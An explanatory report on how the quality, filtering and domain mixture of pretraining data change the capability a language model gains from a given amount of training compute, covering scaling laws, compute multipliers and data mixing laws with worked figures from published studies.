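# How training data quality and mixture change the capability that a given amount of training compute buys

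## How is capability predicted from training compute, and where does the data come in?

A large language model learns by predicting text, and its capability depends on the amount of compute used in training and on the text it learns from. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a given way of building models, predictions and test scores improve so regularly with more compute that developers use small training runs to plan their largest ones. The training text changes how much capability a given amount of compute produces. A developer who cleans and selects text well can match the results of a run several times larger that uses less carefully prepared text.

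This matters most to people outside the company. Suppose a regulator, or a state that has signed a treaty on AI, cannot test a model itself and wants to infer what the model can do from the developer's declaration of how much compute the training took. The usual method is to predict a measure called loss from the compute, and then predict a test score from the loss.

### From parameters and tokens to compute

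A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. Tokens are the units into which software cuts text, usually words or pieces of words. Training compute follows from the two counts:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens that the model reads during training. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open code model, derives the 6 by counting operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter first takes part in two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The training software then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or four more. The formula leaves out some of the work of attention, the step in which a model relates tokens to one another, and the amount left out grows with the length of the passage.

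*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) popularised the estimate. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared it with a detailed count for six models, and the detailed count was between 1% lower and 10% higher. The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network, N is the number of parameters active for each token.

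D counts tokens regardless of their content. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme example of a trillion tokens that are all the word "the". Training a model on them would take the same compute as training it on a trillion tokens of textbooks, but the model would learn almost nothing.

### From compute to loss

Held-out loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not train on, so lower is better. Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted one formula to the results:

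L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. More compute cannot reduce it. A/N^α is the penalty for limited model size, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on limited data. The exponents α and β set how fast these penalties shrink as N and D grow. With the published values of 0.34 and 0.28, doubling the parameters cuts the size penalty by about 21%, and doubling the tokens cuts the data penalty by about 18%.

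For example, Chinchilla, the model the DeepMind team built to test its analysis, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so C is 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9×10^23 FLOP. With the other published constants, E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7, the size penalty is 0.083 and the data penalty is 0.163. Adding these to E gives a predicted loss of about 1.94, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

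These constants have been superseded. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 data points from a published plot and refitted the curve. They found that the original fitting software had stopped too early and that rounding had made the printed constants even less accurate. With their corrected values, the same example gives about 1.97.

A given amount of compute can train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many. A run is compute-optimal when its split between parameters and tokens gives the lowest loss for its compute. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, and the usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. A poor split makes a model less capable for its compute. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, used about as much compute as Chinchilla but had 280 billion parameters and was trained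 on only 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%.

Yet many developers deliberately depart from the optimum. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget, and that a smaller model is cheaper to run once people start using it. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, call the practice over-training. They put Meta's Llama 2 7B at 290 tokens per parameter and its Llama 3 8B at around 1,900. They could still predict the loss of a heavily over-trained model to within 0.7%, using experiments that took 300 times less compute. Such a prediction requires the ratio of tokens to parameters as well as the compute, so a declaration that gives only C leaves the regulator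 with a range of possible losses even when everything about the data is known.

### From loss to a test score

A regulator learns little from a loss of 1.94 about whether a model can write working code, so forecasters add a second step, a curve that relates loss to the score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions). *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the usual form, an S-shaped curve. At high loss, the model is guessing and scores at chance. As loss falls, the score climbs steeply over a middle range and then flattens out near the top. The paper warns that the fitted curve is sensitive to the settings of the fitting procedure.

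Gadre and colleagues tested the whole chain on 104 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on one of three collections of mostly web text. They fitted both steps on small models and then predicted the error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, averaged over 17 tasks, from experiments that used a twentieth of the compute. The relative error of the forecast was 0.05% on one collection, 0.14% on another and 2.9% on the third. Forecasts for single tasks were much less accurate. They missed by between 26% and 82% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a short everyday scene. The team also states that prediction works "among models trained on the same training data". A regulator who applies one developer's curve to another developer's compute figure does not meet that condition.

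Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple skipped the step through loss and fitted benchmark scores directly to training compute in 130 experiments (*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, 2025). Their forecasts for larger models were off by 2.0% on average, compared with more than 6% for the two-step method, in which errors from the first curve feed into the second. Both methods produce a compute-to-capability curve, which relates training compute to some measure of capability for a given training recipe. These curves describe a model at the end of its main training run. Later stages, such as training it to follow instructions, can shift scores substantially without changing that run's compute (*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, 2026).

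### The corpus inside the constants

Every run behind the 2022 constants used the same corpus, DeepMind's MassiveText. It was 45% web pages that DeepMind collected itself, 30% books, 10% pages from C4 (a public set of filtered web text), 10% news, 4% code from GitHub and 1% Wikipedia. Kaplan and colleagues had also used a single corpus, WebText2. The formula has no term for data quality or mixture because neither varied, so the values of E, A, B, α and β reflect the quality and mixture of MassiveText. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) proposes adding an explicit term for data quality, on the grounds that filtering out noisy text can lower loss at the same compute.

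The formula's constants depend on the corpus. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 88 small models on each of six corpora and fitted the formula to each corpus separately. E was 2.15 for FineWeb, a corpus of web pages, 1.33 for a mathematical and scientific corpus, and 0.86 for StarCoder, which is all code. E describes how predictable a corpus is to a model trained on it, and code is more predictable than web prose, so these figures do not rank the corpora. Losses on a common test can be compared. For the correct answers on HellaSwag, the fitted floor, the loss that no amount of further training would get below, was 2.08 for models trained on FineWeb and 2.48 for models trained on StarCoder. Both floors are extrapolated from models of at most 1.7 billion parameters, but taken at face value, they mean that a model trained on code with unlimited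 compute would still not match what web text teaches about everyday scenes.

The 2022 advice on how to split a compute budget between parameters and tokens carries over reasonably well between corpora. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on C4 and on GitHub code, and again found that parameters and tokens should grow at nearly equal rates. However, Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which better data favoured fewer tokens per parameter. The level of capability that a given budget produces does not carry over in the same way.

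In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) plotted loss on general text against loss on the correct answers to test questions for more than 6,000 model checkpoints. Models trained on the same corpus fell on or close to the same line, even when they differed in size, optimiser settings or basic architecture. Changing the corpus moved the line substantially, while removing duplicates from a corpus moved it a little. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that the relationship between loss on the correct answers and the share of questions a model gets wrong looks much the same whatever the training corpus. Most of the dependence on data therefore lies in the step from general loss to task loss, and an outsider who knows only the training compute has measured neither.

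In the Apple experiments, the main models trained on 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics. The team then trained a second set on C4 alone, at 44 compute budgets. The second set's scores on eight general tasks again followed smooth curves, but its scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance at every budget up to 6×10^21 FLOP. Krajewski and colleagues conclude that claims about scaling hold only for a specific data mixture and filtering pipeline.

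A developer can deal with this by measuring. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), for instance, fits two new curves for every dataset it compares, one from compute to loss and one from loss to accuracy. A regulator has no access to the dataset and cannot run the small models needed to fit these curves.

### Compute multipliers and effective compute

Researchers express the advantage of a better training recipe as a compute multiplier, the factor by which a baseline recipe's compute must grow to match the better recipe's result. On a plot of capability against training compute, better data shift the curve to the left, and the multiplier measures the size of the shift. The research group Epoch AI defines effective compute as this multiplier times the actual training compute.

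If the developer in the Chinchilla example switched to a better corpus with a multiplier of 4.7, the run would still use 5.9×10^23 FLOP, and the developer would still declare that figure. But the model would perform like one trained on the baseline corpus with 4.7 times as much compute, or about 2.8×10^24 FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, a baseline run of that size would need about 150 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens. The 2022 formula predicts that its loss would be about 1.89 instead of 1.94. Achieving this 0.05 reduction through compute alone takes nearly five times as much because the loss curve is so flat at this point, which is also why modest improvements in data can substitute for very large amounts of hardware.

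A multiplier is meaningful only relative to a stated baseline, and a poorer baseline corpus gives a larger multiplier. The multiplier also depends on how capability is measured. In Apple's study, the mixed corpus's multiplier over C4 cannot be calculated on a coding test because no C4 run scored above chance. Using a single multiplier also assumes that the two scaling curves are parallel, which Epoch AI calls an oversimplification. If the curves converge or diverge, a multiplier measured on small runs will be wrong for large ones.

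### What developers do to the data

Six kinds of work on the data can shift the curve that relates capability to training compute (C), and none of them changes C as long as the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D) stay the same.

- Developers extract plain text from raw files, stripping out the menus, advertisements and code that surround it on a web page.
- They deduplicate, removing identical or nearly identical documents so that the model does not spend compute on reading the same thing again.
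- They filter, using rules or a trained classifier to decide which documents stay in the training set.
- They mix, setting the proportions of the different domains, such as web pages, code, mathematics, books and academic papers.
- They rewrite, having a model rephrase existing documents or produce new ones, which gives synthetic data.
- They order the material, often keeping the text they consider best for the last part of the run.

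## How much does filtering web text move the curve?

Extraction, deduplication and filtering turn raw web text into a training set, and together they remove almost all of the text. Experiments at Apple give the clearest measure of the effect of filtering, the last step. On average over ten benchmarks, a model trained on filtered text matched a model trained on unfiltered text with 4.7 times as much compute. The figure ranged from 1.8 times on one benchmark to 10.4 times on another.

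### From raw crawl to training set

Most of the web text that developers use comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that regularly copies a large part of the public web. In 2024 the DataComp-LM project (DCLM) extracted 240 trillion tokens from these copies and released them as DCLM-Pool. It also published a set of 53 tests and fixed training recipes for models with 412 million to 7 billion parameters. Teams that use these recipes and tests change only the data, so they can attribute differences in scores to it.

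Web crawls store each page as HTML, the code that tells a browser what to display. A program called an extractor has to separate the main text, such as a recipe, from everything around it. Common Crawl supplies a ready-made text version of every page, but Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, considers that version poorly suited to training. For FineWeb, its own collection of 15 trillion tokens, it extracted the text again from the raw pages, although this was one of the most expensive steps in its pipeline. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) found that the choice among three popular extractors can matter a good deal for particular types of content, although earlier work had found them interchangeable on the usual tests. It also found that running several extractors side by side recovers substantially more text.

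The recipe next has to pass a language check, a list of blocked addresses and a set of handwritten rules. In *TBDFILTERING*, Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues at Google (2026) give the example of C4, whose makers removed every line that did not end in punctuation. That rule removes menu items and buttons, but it would also delete the recipe's list of ingredients. The paper describes such rules as rigid and in constant need of manual tuning.

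Duplicates make up a large part of the text that filtering removes. *CuraWeb* (2026) started with 184.9 billion documents from twelve years of Common Crawl, and removing exact copies left 41.4 billion, or 22.4%. A blocklist of spam and adult sites then cut the total to 39.1 billion. Collections that have already been cleaned lose much less. Held (2026), in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, describes how the open-source project Marin combined 152 published datasets and found that about 12% of the documents were duplicates. Marin also removed every document that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark's answers. This step, called decontamination, removed only 14 billion of 25 trillion tokens, but without it a model could score well because it had already seen the answers.

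In DCLM, these stages cut the pool to a tenth of its size. A quality classifier then kept about a tenth of the remaining documents, which held roughly a sixth of the remaining tokens.

| Stage | Tokens left | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Text extracted from Common Crawl (DCLM-Pool) | 240 trillion | 100% |
| After the language check, rules and deduplication (DCLM-RefinedWeb) | 24 trillion | 10% |
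| After the quality classifier (DCLM-Baseline) | about 3.8 trillion | 1.6% |

Researchers in this field usually use "unfiltered" to mean the text in the middle row, which has already been through the extractor, the rules and deduplication. The multipliers below therefore measure only the effect of the last step.

### How a classifier learns what good text is

DCLM's classifier is a fastText model, a very simple program that computes a probability from the words and short phrases in a document. The DCLM team trained it to distinguish ordinary web pages from a set of positive examples. The positive examples were popular answers from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and text from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers largely written by OpenAI's GPT-4. The team then used the classifier to score every page in the pool by how much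 it resembled the positive examples, and kept the top tenth.

This filter scores a page highly if its vocabulary resembles that of a clear explanation, without checking whether the page is true or well argued. A bread recipe that explains why dough rises will probably score higher than one that only lists quantities. The filter still beat more elaborate ones in DCLM's tests, including some that used a language model to rate each page. The team chose its positive examples by trying various candidates and testing the resulting models on benchmarks, so the benchmarks had already shaped the filter.

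To build FineWeb-Edu, also released in 2024, Hugging Face had Meta's language model Llama 3 70B grade several hundred thousand web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The company then trained a much smaller classifier to predict those grades, because grading several billion pages with the large model would have cost too much. It kept the pages with a predicted grade of 3 or more, about 1.3 trillion tokens.

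Busa-Fekete and colleagues apply each of the large model's judgements to more pages by sorting pages into groups of similar text, and the groups into smaller groups. Their algorithm has the large model grade a few pages from a group. If nearly all are good, it keeps the whole group. If nearly all are bad, it discards the group, and if the sample is mixed, it repeats the process on the smaller groups. The team trained models with 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on 172 billion tokens each, once with randomly selected text and once with filtered text. At equal compute, the filtered text gave significantly better results across eight benchmarks. It also beat text selected with the FineWeb-Edu method, but the team calls this result inconclusive because the two methods used different language models to grade pages.

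### The comparisons of 2024

Most of the early evidence for filtering came from headline comparisons, some of which changed much more than the filter. In one of the cleaner comparisons, switching from FineWeb to its filtered subset, FineWeb-Edu, with the same model and number of tokens raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37%, and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. FineWeb-Edu also matched the MMLU scores of older public corpora with about a tenth of the tokens, which at a fixed model size means about a tenth of the compute. However, this tenfold saving is for MMLU alone, and the filter selects for text that resembles exam material.

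DCLM's best-known result is a 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, that scored 64% on MMLU. Llama 3 8B scored 66% but used 6.6 times as much compute. That ratio can't be read as a compute multiplier for the filter, because the two models came from different developers with different training recipes, and DCLM's training data also included added code and mathematics datasets. Meta had also heavily over-trained its model, so part of the 6.6 reflects Meta's choice of model size.

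Su, Kong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024) point out in *Nemotron-CC* that FineWeb-Edu and DCLM each discard about 90% of their data, which leaves too little for a run as long as Llama 3.1's 15 trillion tokens. To keep more text, they combined several classifiers, because each one finds good pages that the others miss, and had a model rephrase part of the text. They also switched off handwritten filtering rules for pages the classifiers rated highly, which they report yields more text without hurting accuracy. When they trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, the model trained on the best part of their dataset scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU than the one trained on DCLM's data.

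*Nemotron-CC* (Su, 2025, conference version) reports a second, less controlled comparison. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens beat Llama 3.1 8B, which used about the same compute, by 5 points on MMLU but by only 0.5 points on average over ten tasks. Less than half of the model's training tokens came from Nemotron-CC, and everything else about the two training recipes could differ.

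### Apple's benchmark-targeted ranking

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) provides a much better controlled measurement. Researchers at Apple reasoned that developers already tune their filters by checking benchmark scores, so they tested what happens when the filters target the benchmarks openly. Their method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), has three steps.

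First, a small language model converts about 14,000 benchmark questions and a sample of 10 million web documents into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when two texts are similar. Each document then gets a rank among the 10 million for its closeness to each question, and its best rank is its score. A page that closely matches a single science question therefore scores higher than a page that vaguely resembles all the questions. Rewarding average closeness instead lowered the mean benchmark score from 62.2 to 58.2. Finally, a fastText classifier learns to recognise the top 10% of the sample and then classifies the billions of documents in the full pool.

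In one sense this is teaching to the test, but the team took its target questions only from the benchmarks' training portions, which are separate from the test questions. Using the test questions as targets made no real difference (62.4 against 62.3), and neither did removing documents that overlapped with them. The gain seems to come from text on the right subjects in the right style. Even the top-ranked documents resembled the questions only moderately.

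To measure compute multipliers, the team trained over 500 models, 53 for each dataset, with budgets from 6×10^18 to 6×10^21 FLOP. They used the same training recipe for every dataset. Because training loss can't be used to rank datasets, they fitted the two-step curve from compute to accuracy for each benchmark. They then used the curves to find how much compute each dataset needed to reach the same accuracy in compute-optimal runs.

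The team ran the comparison on two pools, DCLM-RefinedWeb and Nemotron-CC. The multiplier against unfiltered text was 4.7 on both. The multiplier against DCLM's classifier was 1.8 on DCLM-RefinedWeb and 2.5 on Nemotron-CC, which the paper's abstract combines into 2.1. If the curves are roughly parallel, dividing 4.7 by 1.8 and by 2.5 suggests that DCLM's own classifier is worth about 2.6 times the compute on DCLM-RefinedWeb and 1.9 times on Nemotron-CC. Both are well below the 6.6 from the comparison with Llama.

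The team also trained larger models, with 7 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens (about 6×10^22 FLOP) and found that the advantage persisted with over-training. The table gives the scores in per cent.

| Pool and selection method | Average of ten benchmarks | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-RefinedWeb, unfiltered | 63.3 | 54.6 | 60.5 |
| DCLM-RefinedWeb, DCLM classifier | 64.8 | 63.1 | 60.4 |
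| DCLM-RefinedWeb, BETR aimed at other benchmarks | 65.0 | 63.1 | 58.3 |
| DCLM-RefinedWeb, BETR aimed at these ten | 66.5 | 62.6 | 63.1 |
| Nemotron-CC, unfiltered | 64.9 | 60.8 | 60.9 |
| Nemotron-CC, NVIDIA's high-quality selection | 65.7 | 67.2 | 61.1 |
| Nemotron-CC, DCLM classifier | 65.9 | 67.3 | 60.8 |
| Nemotron-CC, BETR aimed at other benchmarks | 66.6 | 68.7 | 58.7 |
| Nemotron-CC, BETR aimed at these ten | 67.5 | 68.3 | 64.1 |

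On the first pool, DCLM's classifier raised the MMLU score by 8.5 points but did not change the score on HellaSwag, a test about everyday scenes. A forecaster who checked only one of these benchmarks would misjudge the filter's effect.

The table also helps explain Nemotron-CC's lead over DCLM. Training on NVIDIA's selection gave an MMLU score of 67.2, against 63.1 for DCLM-Baseline. But when Apple's team retrained DCLM's simple classifier for NVIDIA's pool, it did as well as NVIDIA's combination of several classifiers. Most of the lead therefore came from the pool, which NVIDIA had deduplicated more thoroughly and which includes 1.9 trillion tokens of rephrased text. Some of the lead might come from leaked test questions. Apple's team decontaminated the DCLM pool but not NVIDIA's, because matching runs of words cannot detect a question that a model has rephrased.

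### When the filter aims at other tests

A filter might improve a model in general or only on the tests its developer had in mind. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* examines this with a second version of BETR, aimed at 39 benchmarks that do not overlap with the ten used for scoring. This version matched or beat the existing filters on those ten. In the large runs, it scored 65.0 against 64.8 for DCLM's classifier on one pool, which is barely a difference, and 66.6 against 65.9 on the other. The larger multipliers came from the version aimed at the ten scoring benchmarks.

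On the other 39 benchmarks, the model whose training data targeted the ten averaged 44.2, below both the model trained on data from DCLM's classifier (46.3) and the one whose data targeted the 39 (46.4). So compared with the data from DCLM's classifier, the same training set can be worth more compute or less, depending on the benchmarks.

The trade-off was sharper when the filter targeted a single benchmark. In smaller runs of 140 billion tokens, models trained on data selected for WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, scored well on that test but only 27.7% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Selecting data for MMLU gave 53.0%. Targeting many benchmarks seems to make a filter more general. Targeting up to five of the 39 benchmarks brought little benefit on the ten unseen tests, but scores rose steadily as the team added more. Selecting text that resembled GitHub code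 gave 52.3% on the ten tests, worse than the 56.0% from no filter.

The multipliers over unfiltered text are similarly uneven. On Nemotron-CC they were 10.4 for the easier ARC questions, 9.5 for PIQA (a test of physical common sense), 5.2 for MMLU, 2.8 for WebQuestions (factual questions typed into a search engine) and 1.8 for WinoGrande. The team suggests that filtering helps most when the relevant knowledge is in particular documents that a filter can find. Working out what a pronoun refers to, as WinoGrande requires, is a skill that a model can learn from almost any text, so filtering helps less.

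### How strict should the filter be?

All the BETR results above come from keeping the top 10% of tokens. The team also tried keeping 3%, 30% and 100% of Nemotron-CC, and the best share depended on the size of the run. Keeping 3% worked best below about 10^21 FLOP, and keeping 10% worked best around 10^22 FLOP. The paper puts the best share at 30% for runs of 10^23 FLOP. Small models seem to need narrowly selected text, while larger ones can learn from noisier but more varied text.

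The 30% figure is an extrapolation. The largest run behind the fitted curves used 6×10^21 FLOP, about a seventeenth of 10^23. The team summarised the trend in a formula:

F = 4×10^-5 × C^0.25

In the formula, F is the best percentage of tokens to keep and C is the training compute. The formula gives 4% at 10^20 FLOP and about 22% at 10^23, which differs somewhat from the paper's round figures. Taken literally, it reaches 100%, or no filtering, at about 4×10^25 FLOP, but according to the paper, another kind of curve might fit better at such extremes. The trend is much weaker when a developer keeps the model the same size and only adds tokens, which is closer to how companies train small models for wide use.

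A more practical reason to loosen the filter is that good text is limited, which the scaling curves don't account for. The top 10% of Nemotron-CC is only 630 billion tokens, so a developer planning a run of 15 trillion tokens would have to repeat it more than twenty times or add lower-quality text. Some developers no longer use a single cut-off. Held describes how Marin sorts its documents into 40 topics and five quality bands, then uses about 1,000 small training runs to decide how often to draw from each of the 200 groups. Marin keeps the lower bands on the grounds that a model will be given plenty of messy text in use.

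### A written specification in place of the filter

The newest approach, presented in *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, December 2026), replaces the sequence of separate tools with one language model. The model receives a page's raw HTML and a written description of useful training text, then either turns the page into clean text or discards it. For the bread recipe, the same model could keep the list of ingredients as part of the recipe, remove the cookie notice as clutter, and discard the result if it wasn't useful.

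From the same crawled pages, this pipeline produced 13.5 times as many training tokens as DCLM's and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's. Quality also improved, although a higher yield usually lowers it. Liang trained models with 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters and tested them on two sets of evaluations. The models trained on the new text had lower loss than those trained on either older dataset, by up to 12.9% in bits per byte.

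A large language model is far too slow to filter the whole web this way, so Liang trained a chain of three small models to imitate it, the largest with 68 million parameters. Their decisions about which pages to keep matched the large model's 94.6% of the time. Surprisingly, filtering with the small models worked better than filtering with the large one, lowering the best loss by a further 5.3% to 9.1% for the two larger sizes of model trained on the filtered text. Liang used the small models to build Atlantic-CC, a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens, about four and a half times the size of DCLM-Baseline. It would be enough for a training run on the scale of Llama 3.1 without repeating any text.

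*ReScraper* (2026) also reports a gain from using a model to curate text. It replaces the extraction and cleaning tools with one 600-million-parameter model, and the resulting text improved the results of a 2.8-billion-parameter model by a relative 3.8% over the best alternative. In both cases the curating model also uses compute, which is not counted in the training compute of the model that learns from the text.

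### From a percentage to a compute multiplier

A 12.9% reduction in loss could mean an efficiency gain many times larger than 12.9%, because loss falls so slowly as compute grows. The size of the gain depends on how large the run is and on the text used for testing.

Suppose the loss of the baseline recipe follows a curve with a floor, as in the 2022 formula. Written in terms of compute alone, for compute-optimal runs, the curve is

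L = E + kC^(-γ)

where E is again the floor, k is a constant and γ sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks. If a better dataset lowers the loss by a fraction p at the same compute, setting the baseline's loss at MC equal to (1 − p)L and solving for the compute multiplier M gives

M = (1 − pL/(L − E))^(-1/γ)

The important quantity is L − E, the part of the loss that more compute can still remove. Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 constants, which later work has corrected, are good enough for an illustration and give a γ of about 0.15. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens has a predicted loss of 2.58, which is 0.89 above the floor E. Lowering the loss by 1% through compute alone would take about 1.2 times as much compute, and lowering it by 12.9% would take a little over 20 times as much. For Chinchilla, with a loss of 1.94, a 1% reduction would take about 1.7 times as much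 compute. A 12.9% reduction would bring its loss slightly below the floor, which no amount of compute could do with the baseline data. A better dataset might still achieve that reduction, because the floor depends on the corpus, but the gain could not be expressed as a finite compute multiplier.

The amount of compute that a given drop in loss is worth also depends on the test text. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a post by Magic, a company that develops coding agents, reports one training recipe's loss on three kinds of text at roughly 10^21, 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. Between the first two runs, the loss fell by 10% on private code, 12% on research papers and 13% on worked mathematics problems. By interpolation between the runs, cutting the smallest run's loss by 12.9% would take about 9 times the compute when measured on mathematics, 12 times on research papers and 24 times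 on code. Starting from the second run, the same percentage reduction would take about 6 times the compute on mathematics and more than 100 times on code.

These conversions use Magic's curve, so they do not give a multiplier for Atlantic-CC. Measuring one would require training models on the older data from DCLM or NVIDIA at several compute budgets, measuring their loss on Liang's evaluations, and finding the budget at which they match a model trained on Atlantic-CC. The 12.9% is also the largest improvement among several model sizes, evaluations and baselines, so a multiplier calculated from it would be a best case.

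## How do the shares of code, mathematics and other domains change what a model can do?

A quality filter changes a corpus's subject matter as well as its quality, because it keeps more pages on some topics than on others. *Organize the Web* (2025) measured how much of a filter's benefit comes from this shift in content. Matching only the proportions of topics and formats that FineWeb-Edu's filter produces gave up to 84% of the filter's gain. The same method worked considerably worse for DCLM's classifier, so more of that classifier's benefit must come from which pages it picks within a topic.

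Developers also directly set the shares of code, mathematics and other domains, known as the data mixture. A mixture has no single compute multiplier because its effect depends on the task. For a given amount of training compute, adding more code makes a model better at coding but can make it worse at prose.

### One compute figure, several levels of capability

*Chameleon* (2025) compares the perplexity of two 684-million-parameter models trained on different mixtures of the same corpus. Perplexity expresses loss as the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between, so lower is better. One model had lower perplexity than the other on GitHub code (4.01 against 4.20) and scientific papers (7.55 against 8.31), but higher perplexity on books (45.1 against 39.2) and web pages (44.2 against 40.1).

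Test scores also vary with the mixture. In *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained four models with 7 billion parameters, each on 150 billion tokens (6.3×10^21 FLOP). The models differed only in the proportions of their seven training domains: two sets of web pages, GitHub code, books, scientific papers, Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The table gives their scores in per cent.

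| Mixture | MMLU | BoolQ | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The corpus's own proportions | 25 | 51 | 43 | 71 | 65 |
| Equal shares | 30 | 46 | 40 | 70 | 65 |
| Chosen for lowest average loss on the seven domains | 32 | 60 | 40 | 72 | 65 |
| Chosen for lowest loss on OpenHermes | 37 | 67 | 40 | 72 | 65 |

OpenHermes is the collection of instructions and answers that DCLM's team used to train its classifier. Choosing the mixture to suit OpenHermes raised the MMLU score from 25%, the score for guessing, to 37%. It also raised the score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, by 16 points. The WinoGrande score did not change. The mixture with the worst MMLU score did best on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the school science test, but with one run per mixture, a gap of three points could be noise. All four mixtures used the same compute, so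 a regulator who knew only the compute would have predicted the same scores for each.

### How a data mixing law works

A data mixing law is a formula that predicts loss from the proportions of the domains. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, built theirs up from the simplest case, a mixture of GitHub code and web pages. They trained models with 70 million and 160 million parameters on 30 billion tokens, with code making up between 25% and 75% of the data. Part of the loss on code was the same whatever the mixture. The rest shrank by the same factor each time the share of code rose by the same number of percentage points. For example, if going from 25% to 50% code halves this remainder, going from 50% to 75% halves it again.

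With more domains, the formula becomes

L_i = c_i + k_i exp(t_i1 r_1 + t_i2 r_2 + … + t_iM r_M)

L_i is the loss on domain i, and r_1 to r_M are the shares of the M training domains. The constant c_i is the loss that no change of mixture can remove, and k_i scales the rest. Each t_ij describes how training on domain j affects loss on domain i, and is negative if the training lowers that loss and positive if it raises it.

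To test the formula, the team trained models on 32 mixtures of code, books and web pages, fitted the formula to the results from 24 of them and used it to predict the results for the other eight. The average error was 0.037 on code, 0.007 on books and 0.008 on web pages.

This works for one model size and one number of tokens, and nobody can afford dozens of full-sized runs to fit it. Ye and colleagues therefore chain three extrapolations:

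1. They train small models of several sizes on each of 20 mixtures and extend each loss curve to the number of tokens planned for the large run.
2. For each mixture, they use those predictions to extrapolate from the small models to the size of the large one.
3. They fit the mixing law to the 20 predicted losses and search it for the mixture with the lowest loss.

They tried this on a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, choosing the mixture with small models of 70 to 410 million parameters. The chosen mixture reached the default mixture's final loss in 73% of the steps. By the end, the model was as good as one trained on the default mixture for an estimated 48% longer, which at a fixed model size is a compute multiplier of about 1.5. But by the 6ND formula, the small runs together used more than five times the compute of the 1-billion-parameter run, and the final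 run's 6ND does not include that compute. The method saves compute overall only when the final run is much larger than the experiments.

Shukor and colleagues put the mixture, the model size and the number of tokens into one formula:

L = E + 1/(C_1 h_1^γ_1 + … + C_k h_k^γ_k) + A/N^α + B/D^β

This is the 2022 formula with an extra term for the shares of the k domains, h_1 to h_k. Because the new term does not depend on N or D, the best mixture is the same for small and large models. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) points out that this amounts to assuming that mixtures keep their ranking as training runs grow. Shukor and colleagues also fitted a more flexible version in which A and B depend on the mixture, so the best proportions can shift with scale.

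They fitted both versions to models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, then used them to predict the losses of models with 3 and 7 billion. The simpler version was off by 0.3% on C4, 1.2% on GitHub code and 4.5% on Wikipedia. The flexible one cut the error on Wikipedia to 2.1% but raised it to 2.5% on code. These errors matter because lowering the loss by even 1% can take at least a fifth more compute.

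An outsider can't simply put a developer's declared shares into a published law, because the coefficients are specific to particular datasets, and one company's "code" may be far cleaner than another's. The shape of the relationship does carry over to other datasets.

### What adding code and mathematics does

The training mixture affects a model's loss on code much more than its loss on prose. In the three-domain experiment by Ye and colleagues, mixtures ranged from no code to mostly code. Guessing the midpoint of the observed losses, ignoring the mixture, missed by 0.88 on code but by only 0.13 on books and 0.10 on web pages. Leaving code out therefore greatly reduces coding ability, while adding a moderate amount does relatively little harm to prose.

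The same holds for test scores in the Apple experiments described earlier. Models trained on C4 alone never rose above chance on code or mathematics, while models with both in their mixture did. The two groups also trained on different web text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding code or mathematics, but the difference in web text alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

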